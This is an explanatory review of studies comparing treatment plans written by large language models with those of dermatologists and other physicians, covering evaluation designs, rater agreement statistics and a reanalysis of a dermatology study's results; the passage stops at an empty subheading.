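# Treatment plans written by large language models, compared with those of dermatologists and other physicians

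## What does it mean to compare a model's treatment plan with a doctor's?

A treatment plan, or management plan, sets out a patient's tests, drugs and doses, procedures, advice, and follow-up visits. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to prompts, and they will write a treatment plan for anyone who describes a case. In the last few years, researchers have begun to compare these plans with doctors' plans to judge which are better. Much of this work comes from general medicine and cancer care. Some comes from dermatology, where doctors spend much of their time on chronic diseases, such as psoriasis and eczema, that can be treated in several ways.

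Suppose a dermatologist sees a frail woman of 88 with a small, superficial basal cell carcinoma on her back. More Americans get this skin cancer than all other cancers combined, and the low-risk kind grows slowly and almost never spreads. *Development of a patient decision aid* (Junn, Shukla and colleagues, 2020) puts the rate of spread between 0.0029% and 0.55% of cases and compares five options: Mohs surgery (cutting the tumour out in thin layers and checking each under a microscope), ordinary surgery, scraping it off, a cream, or watchful waiting (leaving it alone and monitoring it). Surgery cures more of these tumours than creams or radiation do, according to the American Academy of Dermatology's *Basal cell carcinoma clinical guideline*. But surgery would leave her with a wound now, and she may not live long enough to benefit, since the benefit may be years away.

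Patients in this position make different choices. In *Shared decision-making quality and decisional regret*, which followed 107 people with low-risk superficial tumours, 71% chose something other than surgery after talking it over with their doctor. Waiting has its own risks. Among 89 patients who waited, 47% of the tumours grew, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS)'s summary of *Evaluation of Watchful Waiting and Tumor Behavior*. In *How do we avoid over-treating skin cancer in people with severe frailty*, an article for the British Association of Dermatologists, Powell, Dhesi and colleagues (2025) accept milder treatment, symptom control, active observation or no treatment as reasonable choices for some frail patients, but add that frailty should not become an excuse to withhold treatment that someone needs.

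### Diagnosis and management

Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019), in *Management Reasoning*, distinguish diagnosis from management: a diagnosis can usually be shown to be right or wrong, while most problems can reasonably be managed in several ways. The plan nearly always depends on what the patient wants and what the clinic can offer, neither of which should affect the diagnosis. The plan also changes as the doctor sees how the treatment is going.

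Management reasoning is the thinking that produces the treatment plan. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) define it in *Management reasoning scripts* as how clinicians combine clinical findings, medical knowledge, preferences and the circumstances of the case to decide on treatment, further tests, follow-up and the use of limited resources for a particular patient.

Two good doctors can have the same facts and still choose differently. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, call this context specificity, and they think it largely explains why so few people have tried to test management reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule found by chance in a hospital patient. The right step might be an immediate biopsy if the patient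 is unlikely to come back, a later biopsy if the health system can be relied on to arrange it, a PET scan for someone who dreads an invasive procedure, or repeat imaging for someone not expected to live long.

The term "context specificity" also covers a kind of error. Boyle, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *On context specificity and management reasoning*, use it for cases where a doctor sees two patients with identical histories and findings but decides differently because of something in the surroundings. They put 20 senior medical students through two simulated encounters with the same clinical content, one of which contained distractions. The students' management scores averaged 5.48 without the distractions and 3.5 with them. Two plans may therefore differ because of a patient's wishes, a local habit or a mistake, and a rater who sees only the written plans often can't tell which.

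Doctors often disagree about how to manage the same case. *Diagnostic Concordance in Tertiary Teledermoscopy* covers 290 cases that dermatologists sent to experts in reading magnified images of the skin. The dermatologist and the expert fully agreed on management in 25.9% of cases and disagreed in 46.5%. The second figure overstates the conflict, because in most of those cases one side had proposed no plan. Among the other cases, the two sides still disagreed about a quarter of the time, and some of that must come from disagreement over what the lesion was.

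A multiple-choice exam can't accommodate any of this. If the case of the 88-year-old were a question with five options, the examiner would have to either mark defensible answers wrong or add details until only one was defensible, which would do the candidate's reasoning for them. Because the question lists the options, it also can't show whether a candidate would have forgotten one. Multiple choice works well enough for facts. Palepu and colleagues used it for questions about drugs, drawn from the US and UK formularies, but used simulated consultations to assess the plans themselves. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, point out that LLMs have already reached the ceiling of the standard knowledge tests, and that it remains unclear whether this knowledge carries over into safe management.

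### What the model does when someone asks for a plan

An LLM continues the text of a prompt a small piece at a time, basing each piece on the text so far and on patterns it learned in training. With a plain prompt, the model looks nothing up. It has only the vignette (a short written case that researchers make up for a study) and what it learned in training, which may be out of date. Sengupta and Panda (2025) used a plain prompt in *Divergent Realities*, which compared two models with ten dermatologists. The prompt was the same for every case. It asked for the best strategy with doses and ended "just write in 2/3 sentences what the doctor should do".

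Other systems search a library of documents before writing a plan, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. AMIE is a research system that Google built on its Gemini models, and the version that Palepu and colleagues tested could search 627 guideline documents. For each patient, the model writes up to five search queries and retrieves about six documents. It then uses those documents to draft four plans and merges them into one that cites the guidelines. The developers aimed to complete the whole process within a minute.

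A result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. When Wu and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged complete answers, general-purpose LLMs did better, but the retrieval tools made for doctors did worse. A study's date also matters because most of the models in these studies are older than the ones people use now.

### Four ways to run the comparison

The most direct way to compare treatment plans is blinded scoring, in which doctors and models write plans for the same cases and raters score them with the names removed. Sengupta and Panda asked for one overall score per plan. Goh and colleagues had experts write a scoring rubric for each case, with credit for every answer the experts thought reasonable. Wrong answers lost no points, and Goh and colleagues warn that longer answers may have scored higher simply because they were longer. Blinded scoring can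 show what doctors think of plans written from the same facts, but not whether the patient would have got better. It also can't show whether the writer would have asked the right questions, because the case description already includes the answers.

Checking a plan against a reference takes less work. The reference may be a guideline or the decision of a tumour board, a meeting where several specialists decide a cancer patient's treatment. The result is a rate of agreement, called concordance. High concordance shows that a model can reproduce accepted practice, but low concordance is harder to interpret because a plan can differ from the reference and be just as good.

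The score also depends on which reference the plan is compared with. The American guideline, from the AAD, recommends early and complete treatment of basal cell carcinoma and reserves nonsurgical options for low-risk tumours or patients who shouldn't have surgery. In their British article, Powell and colleagues say doctors should first find out how frail the patient is. A model that advised leaving the 88-year-old's tumour alone would be in line with the British article but could well lose marks against the American guideline. Even a plan that fully agrees with its reference may not reflect good reasoning. When Cook, Stephenson and colleagues watched ten staged consultations, they counted it as a fault if a doctor repeated a guideline without understanding the reasons for it.

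In a consultation study, the doctor or the model has to gather the facts before planning treatment. Palepu and colleagues had actors play patients in 100 scenarios of three visits each. The actors went through every scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians (PCPs), the general doctors whom patients see first. The order was random, and the actors weren't told which one they were chatting with. This tests far more of a doctor's job than a vignette does, but the format can still favor one side. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a small pilot with automatic scoring. When both sides could only type, AMIE's treatment plans scored 61.3% and the PCPs' 53.8%. With sound and video, AMIE's scored 62.5% and the PCPs' 67.5%. The margins of error overlap widely, so neither lead is secure, but doctors do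 seem to do worse when they can only type.

Real patients present difficulties that actors leave out, such as muddled stories and complaints that turn out to be about something else. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment. The researchers kept AMIE's treatment plans from both patients and doctors, so the study can't show what would have happened to a patient who followed one. The doctors also had more information than AMIE, because they met the patient and could read AMIE's transcript and its list of possible diagnoses before deciding what to do.

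Wu and colleagues measure potential harm instead. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, in ten fields including dermatology, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, from those that would do serious harm to those that would be dangerous to leave out. A plan can therefore contain errors of commission (recommending something harmful or unneeded) or omission (leaving out something the patient needs). The physicians could mark actions as equivalent alternatives, which partly avoids the problem of assuming that each case has a single right answer. A "do nothing" plan serves as a baseline because inaction can also harm patients.

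This design is good at finding gaps in plans that read well. It gives an estimate of what could go wrong if someone followed a plan exactly, but no patient is actually treated. The ratings are judgements, mostly by specialists at academic hospitals. The program that matched plans to the list often scored an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it.

### Which doctor?

The clinicians compared with the models differ from study to study, though a headline could call them all "doctors". Sengupta and Panda compared their models with dermatologists writing about skin disease, some just out of training and some with 15 years of practice. Palepu and colleagues used general doctors, and specialists graded the results. In the Boston study, 62 of the 100 patients saw attending physicians (fully qualified doctors), 26 saw residents, who are still in training and whose final plans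 an attending oversaw, and 12 saw nurse practitioners.

The difference is large in the harm study. Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalists cases drawn from questions that a generalist had already found hard enough to send to a specialist. This fairly represents care in places where patients wait months to see a specialist. But a model that does better than those generalists would not necessarily do better than the dermatologist who would have answered the question.

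Many dermatology papers contain no plan by a doctor. The researchers ask a model for advice, then have dermatologists grade it or check it against a guideline. A score of 4 out of 5 in such a paper is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the same raters would have given a colleague. On the rubrics of Goh and colleagues, physicians using their usual reference works averaged 35.7%, which would look like a bad fail on its own, even though the rubrics have no pass mark.

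### Hiding the author

Raters may mark a plan up or down because they know a machine wrote it, so careful researchers blind them by hiding who wrote each plan. Raters could still guess from the length, since models tend to write more than doctors. Researchers therefore also normalise the plans, which means rewriting them all in one style and at a similar length. Sengupta and Panda had GPT-4 do this for all 60 of their plans, then checked by hand that no clinical content had changed.

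Brodeur and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite every plan under the same three headings (diagnostic steps, treatment steps, follow-up). They also cut the two lists of possible diagnoses for each patient to equal length and audited 270 of the results. When they asked the raters to guess the author, the raters were right in 59% of cases (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%), compared with 50% expected by chance. Some clues may therefore have survived, though not many. Because a rewrite can't hide content, an unusual drug or a long string of tests might still point to the author.

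Normalisation also removes things that a patient or a colleague might value, such as an explanation, a sensible order of steps or a kind tone. Trimming plans to equal length removes some of the detail from a more thorough plan. Normalisation also can't restore advice that nobody wrote down. The Boston doctors' plans came from the patients' charts, where a doctor may not record advice given aloud, and raters can't give credit for advice missing from the chart.

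## What makes a plan good, and do raters agree on it?

Researchers haven't settled on what to score, even when the plans are anonymous and written in one style. The simplest method is to give each plan a single mark. Sengupta and Panda used a mark from 0 to 10 that covered efficacy, safety, patient-centredness, feasibility and overall clinical appropriateness.

One of the cases was a 52-year-old man with psoriasis and several heart and circulation problems who was hesitant about injections. Suppose one plan gives him the most effective injection and ignores his reluctance, while another gives him a weaker tablet that he would take. Both could get a 7, and nobody reading the scores could tell that one plan was strong on efficacy and the other on patient-centredness. A dangerous plan could also get a passing score if the rater liked the rest of it. A single score does let a rater weigh each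 criterion as the case demands, since a side effect that hardly matters in one patient may rule out the drug in another, but it doesn't show what weights the rater used.

### Scoring the parts separately

Other researchers ask for several marks. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management*, Mijares, Bisch and colleagues (2026) tested Dermflow, a commercial program that questions a patient about a skin problem and writes a plan. Two dermatologists marked its plans, and those of a general-purpose model, on eight five-point items. Four items covered the whole plan (appropriateness, safety, usefulness to a dermatologist, and screening for associated conditions) and four covered its parts (diagnostic tests, treatment, counselling and monitoring). Separate marks show where a plan is weak. Dermflow averaged 4.15 for monitoring but 3.57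 for screening. No item measures whether the plan suits what the patient wants. Counselling comes closest, but a plan can include thorough counselling about a treatment the patient would refuse. The items also overlap, so one dangerous dose could lower the marks for safety, appropriateness, usefulness and treatment.

In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), five oncologists rated plans for correctness, currency (whether the plan follows current guidelines), safety, readability and completeness. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists first judged how far a model's recommendation agreed with a tumour board's decision, then rated the recommendation's clarity, clinical applicability, coverage, supporting evidence and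 agreement with guidelines. The scale had four points and no neutral option, so that the oncologists had to take a side.

*TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts, criticises and revises a treatment plan. Medical experts rated each plan from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions: agreement with scientific consensus, completeness, accuracy, whether the reasoning supports the treatment, fit to the patient's condition, potential harm, and bias against particular groups of patients. They then chose between plans side by side. The list is sensible, but the system's built-in critic uses the same seven dimensions, so the model could revise its plans towards the criteria the experts would use. The doctors' plans came from published case reports, and those doctors had no such list. Li and colleagues attribute the doctors' lower scores partly to brevity, because busy doctors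 often leave out their criteria for choosing a treatment.

Palepu and colleagues used two instruments to compare AMIE with primary care physicians. One had 15 questions, five each on the whole plan, the tests and the treatments. Specialists judged, for example, whether a treatment was precise enough, with a drug's name, dose and frequency and not just its class. They also marked whether any conflict with a guideline was justified. For the analysis, Palepu and colleagues reduced every answer to favourable or unfavourable, which made the results easy to compare but lost detail. A treatment "moderately" aligned with guidelines counted the same as one "extremely" aligned, and a plan could get a favourable mark for its guideline references even if some of them were inappropriate.

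Their other instrument covers ten features of management reasoning, each rated from very poor to excellent. The features include choosing between several defensible options, weighing the patient's preferences, sharing decisions, adjusting the plan over time and predicting what will happen. The actors who played the patients also rated seven of the ten. Of all these instruments, this one matches the concept of management reasoning most closely, but raters need a consultation to use it, because they can't judge shared decision-making from a two-sentence plan. Palepu and colleagues also left out one feature from the original research, knowledge of how the local health system works, because it would be specific to particular clinics.

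Another way to judge a plan is to count its mistakes. In *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, Mondal, Naskar and colleagues (2025) compared diabetes plans with reference plans and counted missing drugs, unneeded drugs and wrong doses.

| Used by | What raters record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and Panda | One overall score, 0 to 10 | The rater's view of the whole plan | The reasons for the score |
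| Mijares and colleagues | Eight items, 1 to 5 | Which part of the plan is weak | The patient's preferences |
| Lyu and colleagues | Five items, 1 to 5 | Medical quality, apart from readability | Preferences and feasibility |
| Babic and colleagues | Agreement with a tumour board, then five items, 1 to 4 | Whether a board could use the advice | Safety as a separate item |
| Li and colleagues | Seven items, 1 to 5, then a choice between plans | Fit to the patient's condition; potential harm | Preferences and feasibility |
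| Palepu and colleagues, 15 questions | Favourable or unfavourable | Precision and use of guidelines | Degrees of quality |
| Palepu and colleagues, ten features | Ten items, very poor to excellent | Preferences, shared decisions, follow-up | Knowledge of the local health system |
| Mondal and colleagues | Counts of drug errors | Exact differences from a reference | How serious each error is; advice and tests |

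### What an average can hide

Researchers often average the separate marks they collect, so a high score on one item can offset a low score on another. Lyu and colleagues included an ordinary Llama model as a baseline. Oncologists gave its plans 2.72 for safety, compared with 4.22 for plans written by other oncologists. But they scored the Llama plans higher than the oncologists' for readability (4.22 against 4.19) and completeness (3.77 against 3.52), so a hospital choosing on those two items alone would have picked the Llama model despite its low safety score.

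Lyu and colleagues' own model beat the oncologists by 0.14 of a point on the combined score. Nearly all of that lead came from readability and completeness, while the two sides were level on correctness, safety and how up to date the plans were. Similarly, experts preferred TheraAgent's plans to the doctors' in 86% of comparisons overall, but in only 51% on harm control.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses decision quality as its main result and scores adherence to safety limits separately. Each patient has a checklist, and specialists check that every item tests a single requirement that a rater can verify. This should reduce the influence of raters' personal preferences, but a good plan may still score poorly if the checklist's writers didn't think of it.

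### A worked example: 50 patients with diabetes

Mondal and colleagues used the records of 50 real patients with type 2 diabetes from one author's private practice in West Bengal. Three physicians and GPT-4, now an old model, each wrote a plan for every patient. Two researchers, including the patients' own doctor, wrote the reference plans from American diabetes guidelines. A third researcher compared every plan with the reference. The methods section describes no attempt to hide from this researcher which plans were GPT-4's.

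On average, GPT-4 left out more drugs that the patient needed than the physicians did (1.76 vs. 1.15) but added fewer unneeded ones (0.40 vs. 0.68). Both differences were statistically significant. The difference in wrong doses was not (0.86 for GPT-4 vs. 0.74 for the physicians). Which plans are better therefore depends on whether untreated disease or overprescribing is the greater concern.

To get a single result, Mondal and colleagues devised an error score, where lower is better:

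error score = (missing drugs + unneeded drugs + wrong doses) ÷ (drugs the patient already takes + 1)

GPT-4 averaged 0.46 and the physicians 0.41, with no statistically significant difference. Mondal and colleagues took this to suggest that the plans were of comparable quality, but the result is too imprecise to support that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the physicians' favour to 0.05 in GPT-4's, and 0.14 is about a third of the physicians' average score.

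Parts of the formula are also debatable. To allow for complicated cases, it divides the number of errors by one plus the number of drugs the patient already takes, so three errors give a score of 0.6 for a patient on four drugs but 3 for a patient on none. Omitting a drug also removes the chance of an error in its dose.

Above all, the formula gives every error the same weight. On average, the physicians made 2.57 errors per plan and GPT-4 made 3.02. If each unneeded drug counted three times, GPT-4 would do slightly better, with 3.82 against the physicians' 3.93. Counting each missing drug twice would instead widen the physicians' lead to more than a point. The data don't show which weighting is right, and a doctor might reasonably use different ones for a frail patient and a fit one.

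Weighting all errors equally also hides how dangerous some of them are. Mondal and colleagues found safety problems in eight of GPT-4's 50 plans (16%). Five raised the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and another continued the diabetes drug saxagliptin in a patient with heart failure. In the error score, continuing that drug would count the same as adding a harmless vitamin. The researchers checked only GPT-4's plans for safety, so we don't know how the 16% compares with the physicians' rate.

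### Measuring agreement

When several doctors score the same plans, the scores vary for two reasons: some plans are better than others, and doctors see the same plan differently. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from the plans:

ICC = variation between plans ÷ (variation between plans + variation between raters of the same plan)

An ICC of 1 means the raters agree perfectly. Near 0, a plan's score depends almost entirely on who gave it.

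An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's score or of the average of several raters' scores. The ICC of the average is higher because differences between raters partly cancel out. With k raters, it is k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), where ICC is the value for one rater. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on diabetes counselling, reports 0.272 for a single clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* reports 0.109 for one clinician and 0.379 for the average of five. Quoting only the higher figures would make the raters seem to agree much more than they did.

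Sengupta and Panda report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.561 (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.741) but don't say which kind it is. If it describes a single dermatologist's ratings, a little over half the variation in scores came from differences between the plans. If it describes the average of all ten dermatologists' ratings, the ICC for one dermatologist would be only about 0.11.

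The diabetes figures need even more care. Mondal and colleagues report ICCs of 0.672 for missing drugs, 0.512 for unneeded drugs and 0.588 for doses, but these are for the average of three physicians. The equivalents for one physician are roughly 0.41, 0.26 and 0.32. The three physicians wrote the plans and one researcher scored them, so the ICCs measure how much the physicians tended to make more errors on the same patients. They can't show whether a second scorer would have counted the same errors.

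Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if they had assigned the same scores at random. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Babic and colleagues report an alpha of 0.633 for the melanoma ratings, so the oncologists disagreed about 37% as much as chance would produce.

For the same ratings, they also report 0.704 on Gwet's AC2 and 0.76 on Cronbach's alpha. One reason such figures differ is that the statistics treat chance differently, which matters when nearly all the plans get good marks. Suppose two doctors each approve 90 plans out of 100 and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, so they achieved only 8 of the 18 possible agreements beyond chance. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found a similar effect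 when most marks were bad: physicians judged most answers from two small models wrong, and raw agreement was high but agreement corrected for chance was lower. In the melanoma study, between 79% and 94% of each model's ratings were in the top half of the scale.

### How much do raters agree?

Agreement varies widely between studies and between criteria. The oncologists in the colorectal cancer study agreed most on completeness (alpha 0.849) and readability (0.757), the two items on which the model scored higher than their colleagues. They agreed least on safety (0.645) and correctness (0.626). In the diabetes counselling study, the ICC for a single clinician's ratings was highest for empathy and actionability (both 0.324) and lowest for clinical accuracy (0.087). Raters in both studies therefore agreed less on whether the content was correct than on softer qualities such as readability or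 empathy. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), on simulated video consultations, reported a more expected pattern, with moderate to high agreement on management plans and poor agreement on explaining things clearly and addressing the patient's concerns.

Raters can agree more on a plan's total score than on its parts. In *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI*, six reviewers scored blood pressure plans. Their ICC was 0.59 for the total, but 0.46 for reliability and safety and 0.42 for following guidelines. Reviewers who disagree about safety can still give similar totals, which is another reason to report safety separately.

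Raters can agree closely. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists rated 180 answers about sexually transmitted infections, and their ICCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Such questions probably leave less room for judgement than a plan for a particular patient. Some researchers report no figure. Mijares and colleagues mention "moderate absolute agreement" without a coefficient and list the omission as a limitation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, four neurologists scored plans, but the researchers didn't calculate agreement because there were so few reviewers, even though two are enough to calculate it.

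### What this means for small differences

In Sengupta and Panda's study, the dermatologists' plans scored 0.46 points higher out of 10 than the models' plans. Even if the ICC of 0.561 describes a single rater, the spread of the scores implies that two dermatologists marking the same plan would differ by about 1.3 points on average. One dermatologist's score is therefore very weak evidence of whether one plan is better than another. Averaging hundreds of scores can still reveal a small gap because individual raters' quirks partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove preferences the raters share, such as a liking for the drugs they all prescribe. Raters with the same preference can agree closely and still be wrong, so high agreement doesn't solve this problem either.

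Disagreement among raters also makes real differences harder to detect. When a small study finds no significant difference between doctors' plans and a model's, the plans may be equally good, or the scores may have been too noisy to reveal a difference.

Replacing the strictest raters would probably not improve agreement much. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether models' answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, while the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was due to the particular case or to chance. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, which makes it harder to compare plans by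 two competent authors.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that raters would split, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Researchers could make vignettes clearer, for example by specifying whether the man with psoriasis has refused injections or is only nervous about them. The gain might be small, since these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

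## Do dermatologists rate a model's plans as highly as their colleagues' plans?

In 2025, Sengupta and Panda, two dermatologists in Kolkata, compared treatment plans from ten dermatologists practising in India with plans from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. The dermatologists rated GPT-4o's plans about as highly as their colleagues' plans, and o3's about half a point lower out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then scored the same plans and put both models ahead of all ten dermatologists. Sengupta and Panda say that o3's plans were too advanced for the dermatologists, but they give no example of such a plan, and several more ordinary explanations fit the scores equally well.

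### The cases and the plans

Sengupta and Panda wrote five vignettes, none with a single correct answer:

- the man of 52 with psoriasis and heart problems who is hesitant about injections
- a woman of 29 with acne linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition, who wants to conceive soon
- a woman of 34 with severe atopic dermatitis (eczema) who might start a biologic, a type of drug made in living cells, but who recently came into contact with tuberculosis
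- a frail, elderly woman with osteoporosis and bullous pemphigoid, a blistering disease, whose first steroid treatment failed
- a woman of 40 with brown skin and melasma (dark patches, usually on the face), whose skin darkened after an earlier procedure

In each case, something about the patient complicates an obvious treatment. Isotretinoin works well for severe acne but causes birth defects, and more steroids would weaken the elderly woman's bones further.

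The ten dermatologists were invited personally, were not paid, and knew the study's purpose and design. The two models wrote their plans on 18 April 2025. GPT-4o was the general-purpose model behind ChatGPT at the time. The version of o3 had been released two days earlier, and OpenAI had built it to work through a problem in steps before answering. Each dermatologist and each model wrote one plan for each of the five cases, for a total of 60 plans.

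The dermatologists and the models may have been answering slightly different questions. Sengupta and Panda write that they asked everyone for a practical, actionable strategy, but they prompted the models for "the optimum treatment strategy and next best step until next visit" without mentioning practicality, cost or India. That wording may lead a model to choose the drug with the best trial results, when a doctor asked for a practical plan might choose one that the patient can buy nearby.

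GPT-4 then normalised all 60 plans before the scoring began.

### Two rounds of scoring

In the first round, each of the ten dermatologists scored 11 plans per case, nine by colleagues and two by the models. Nobody scored their own plans. They saw the plans in random order with the authors hidden, and gave 550 scores in total. In the second round, on 3 June 2025, Gemini scored each of the 60 plans once, using the same instructions and scale.

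Sengupta and Panda report that the dermatologists gave human plans an average score of 7.62 and the models' plans 7.16. Gemini gave the human plans 6.79 and the models' plans 7.75. The table shows the average score each author's plans received, with the dermatologists lettered in the order their colleagues ranked them.

| Author | Dermatologists' average | Rank | Gemini's average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
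| Dermatologist A | 8.17 | 1 | 6.20 | 11 |
| Dermatologist B | 7.84 | 2 | 6.86 | 8 |
| Dermatologist C | 7.81 | 3 | 7.00 | 6 |
| Dermatologist D | 7.71 | 4 | 7.12 | 5 |
| Dermatologist E | 7.43 | 5 | 6.84 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7.38 | 6 | 7.30 | 2 |
| Dermatologist F | 7.29 | 7 | 6.90 | 7 |
| Dermatologist G | 7.27 | 8 | 7.22 | 3 |
| Dermatologist H | 7.25 | 9 | 6.64 | 10 |
| Dermatologist I | 7.20 | 10 | 7.16 | 4 |
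| o3 | 6.97 | 11 | 8.20 | 1 |
| Dermatologist J | 6.87 | 12 | 6.00 | 12 |

Sengupta and Panda call this a "profound" evaluator effect and describe the two rankings as a near-perfect inversion. They also write that the dermatologists ranked o3 last, but it came 11th of 12.

### Recalculating the results

The figures in this part are new calculations from the published tables, except where the text says that Sengupta and Panda reported them.

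If the paper's table is correct, the dermatologists preferred human plans to the models' plans by about 0.31 points, not the 0.46 the paper reports. The ten dermatologists' averages in the table have a mean of 7.48, but the paper reports 7.62. Each of those averages comes from 45 scores, so weighting can't explain the difference. The models' two averages have a mean of 7.18, but the paper reports 7.16. Gemini's reported averages do match its table.

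Most of the 0.31-point gap comes from o3. GPT-4o scored 0.10 points below the average dermatologist and higher than five of the ten, while o3 scored 0.51 points below the average and higher than only one. The highest and lowest scoring dermatologists were 1.30 points apart, a much larger difference than that between either model and the average dermatologist.

The statistical test is weaker than it looks, too. Sengupta and Panda used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes pairs of scores, ranks the differences by size and checks whether they mostly point the same way. They don't say what they paired, but the natural pairing is by case: the average human score against the average model score. If there were no real difference, each of the five cases would be equally likely to favour either side, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 equally likely patterns. The chance that all five favour the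 side named in advance is

p = 1/32 = 0.03125

The paper reports p = 0.0313 in both rounds, which is the value a one-sided test gives when all five cases go the same way. So the human plans probably scored higher in all five cases when dermatologists rated them, and lower in all five when Gemini did. The value also suggests that the test was one-sided, meaning that it counted only differences in one direction. Such a test is fair if the researchers chose the direction beforehand, but here they would have had to predict opposite directions for the two rounds, and the paper mentions no such prediction. The two-sided value is 0.0625, which is the lowest that five cases can give and still misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. Five out of five is some evidence of a preference, but more cases would have shown whether it was real.

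Sengupta and Panda also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and between raters. In this analysis, o3's plans scored lower than the dermatologists' plans (p = 0.012). As they describe it, the model did not account for o3's 50 scores covering only five plans. Ten raters' scores for one plan are much better evidence about that plan than about what o3 would write for the next patient, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-value implies. Sengupta and Panda do not report a result from this analysis for GPT-4o.

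The two rankings are not close to being reversed. Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, is about −0.19 for all 12 authors. For the ten dermatologists alone it is about −0.04, so a dermatologist's rank among colleagues was almost no guide to the rank Gemini would give. With so few authors, the correlation for all 12 could plausibly lie between about −0.7 and 0.4, but that range excludes a near-perfect reversal.

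GPT-4o got nearly the same average score from the dermatologists and from Gemini (7.38 and 7.30). It rose from sixth to second because Gemini scored the dermatologists' plans 0.69 points lower on average than their colleagues had. If Gemini had given just one of GPT-4o's plans half a point less, GPT-4o would have come third. Gemini scored o3 1.23 points higher than the dermatologists did, but it also scored Dermatologist A, the colleagues' favourite, 1.97 points lower. A theory about why humans undervalue AI can't explain Dermatologist A's lower score, since a human wrote those plans.

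### Were o3's plans too new?

Sengupta and Panda believe that o3 drew on the latest research from around the world and proposed plans "potentially involving novel molecules or unconventional strategies" that were not yet common in India. On this view, the dermatologists marked the plans down for being unfamiliar, while Gemini recognised the evidence behind them. Sengupta and Panda suggest several biases that might explain the lower marks, such as the dermatologists' preference for their usual methods, but didn't measure any of them.

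Sengupta and Panda don't name any drug that o3 recommended, so readers can't check whether any of its plans were novel. They posted the paper on 8 July 2025 and promised to release the vignettes, the plans and the individual scores with the final published version. Searches in December 2026 found neither a journal version nor the promised material.

The idea is plausible, because some drugs do reach India late. Tildrakizumab, a biologic for psoriasis, was already on sale in 35 countries when its maker launched it in India some months after the study (Das, *Sun Pharma launches blockbuster plaque psoriasis drug Ilumya in India*). If o3 had proposed that drug, an Indian dermatologist might never have prescribed it. But tildrakizumab is injected, and the man with psoriasis was hesitant about injections, so even a dermatologist who knew the drug well could mark the plan down for ignoring his hesitancy.

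### Unfamiliar or infeasible?

Sengupta and Panda treat "not widely available" and "not widely practised" as nearly the same thing, but the two lead to different conclusions about a low score. The score reflects a gap in the dermatologists' knowledge if they didn't know about a good treatment, but a fault in the plan if they knew the treatment well and also knew that the patient couldn't get it or pay for it.

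Cost could easily affect these ratings. *Uphill battle*, an article on inflammatory bowel disease, estimates that a year of the biologic adalimumab costs a patient in India about $2,908, compared with $42 for methotrexate injections. It puts the average monthly income at about $410, so a year of adalimumab would cost about seven months' income. Dermatologists prescribe both drugs for psoriasis. The doses differ from those for bowel disease, but probably not by enough to offset a nearly seventyfold difference in cost.

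In a later survey, *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (Sengupta, Panda and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 377 dermatologists said that the cost of therapy was a challenge in their work, and 24.9% said the same of keeping up with new research and treatments. This evidence is indirect. Only about 8% of the dermatologists whom the survey reached replied, and people who have missed a new treatment may not know that they have. Still, if one of these respondents had given an expensive new drug a low mark, its price would be a more likely reason than not knowing about the drug.

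The scoring rules made the problem worse. The single score had to cover five things, including feasibility, yet the instructions also told raters to assume that there were no constraints. It's hard to see how anyone could do both. Gemini may have ignored cost and availability as instructed, but Sengupta and Panda suspect that the dermatologists, who deal with both every day, did not manage to. If they are right, part of the disagreement comes from how each side read the instructions and has little to do with how well either understands medicine.

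### Western habits and local habits

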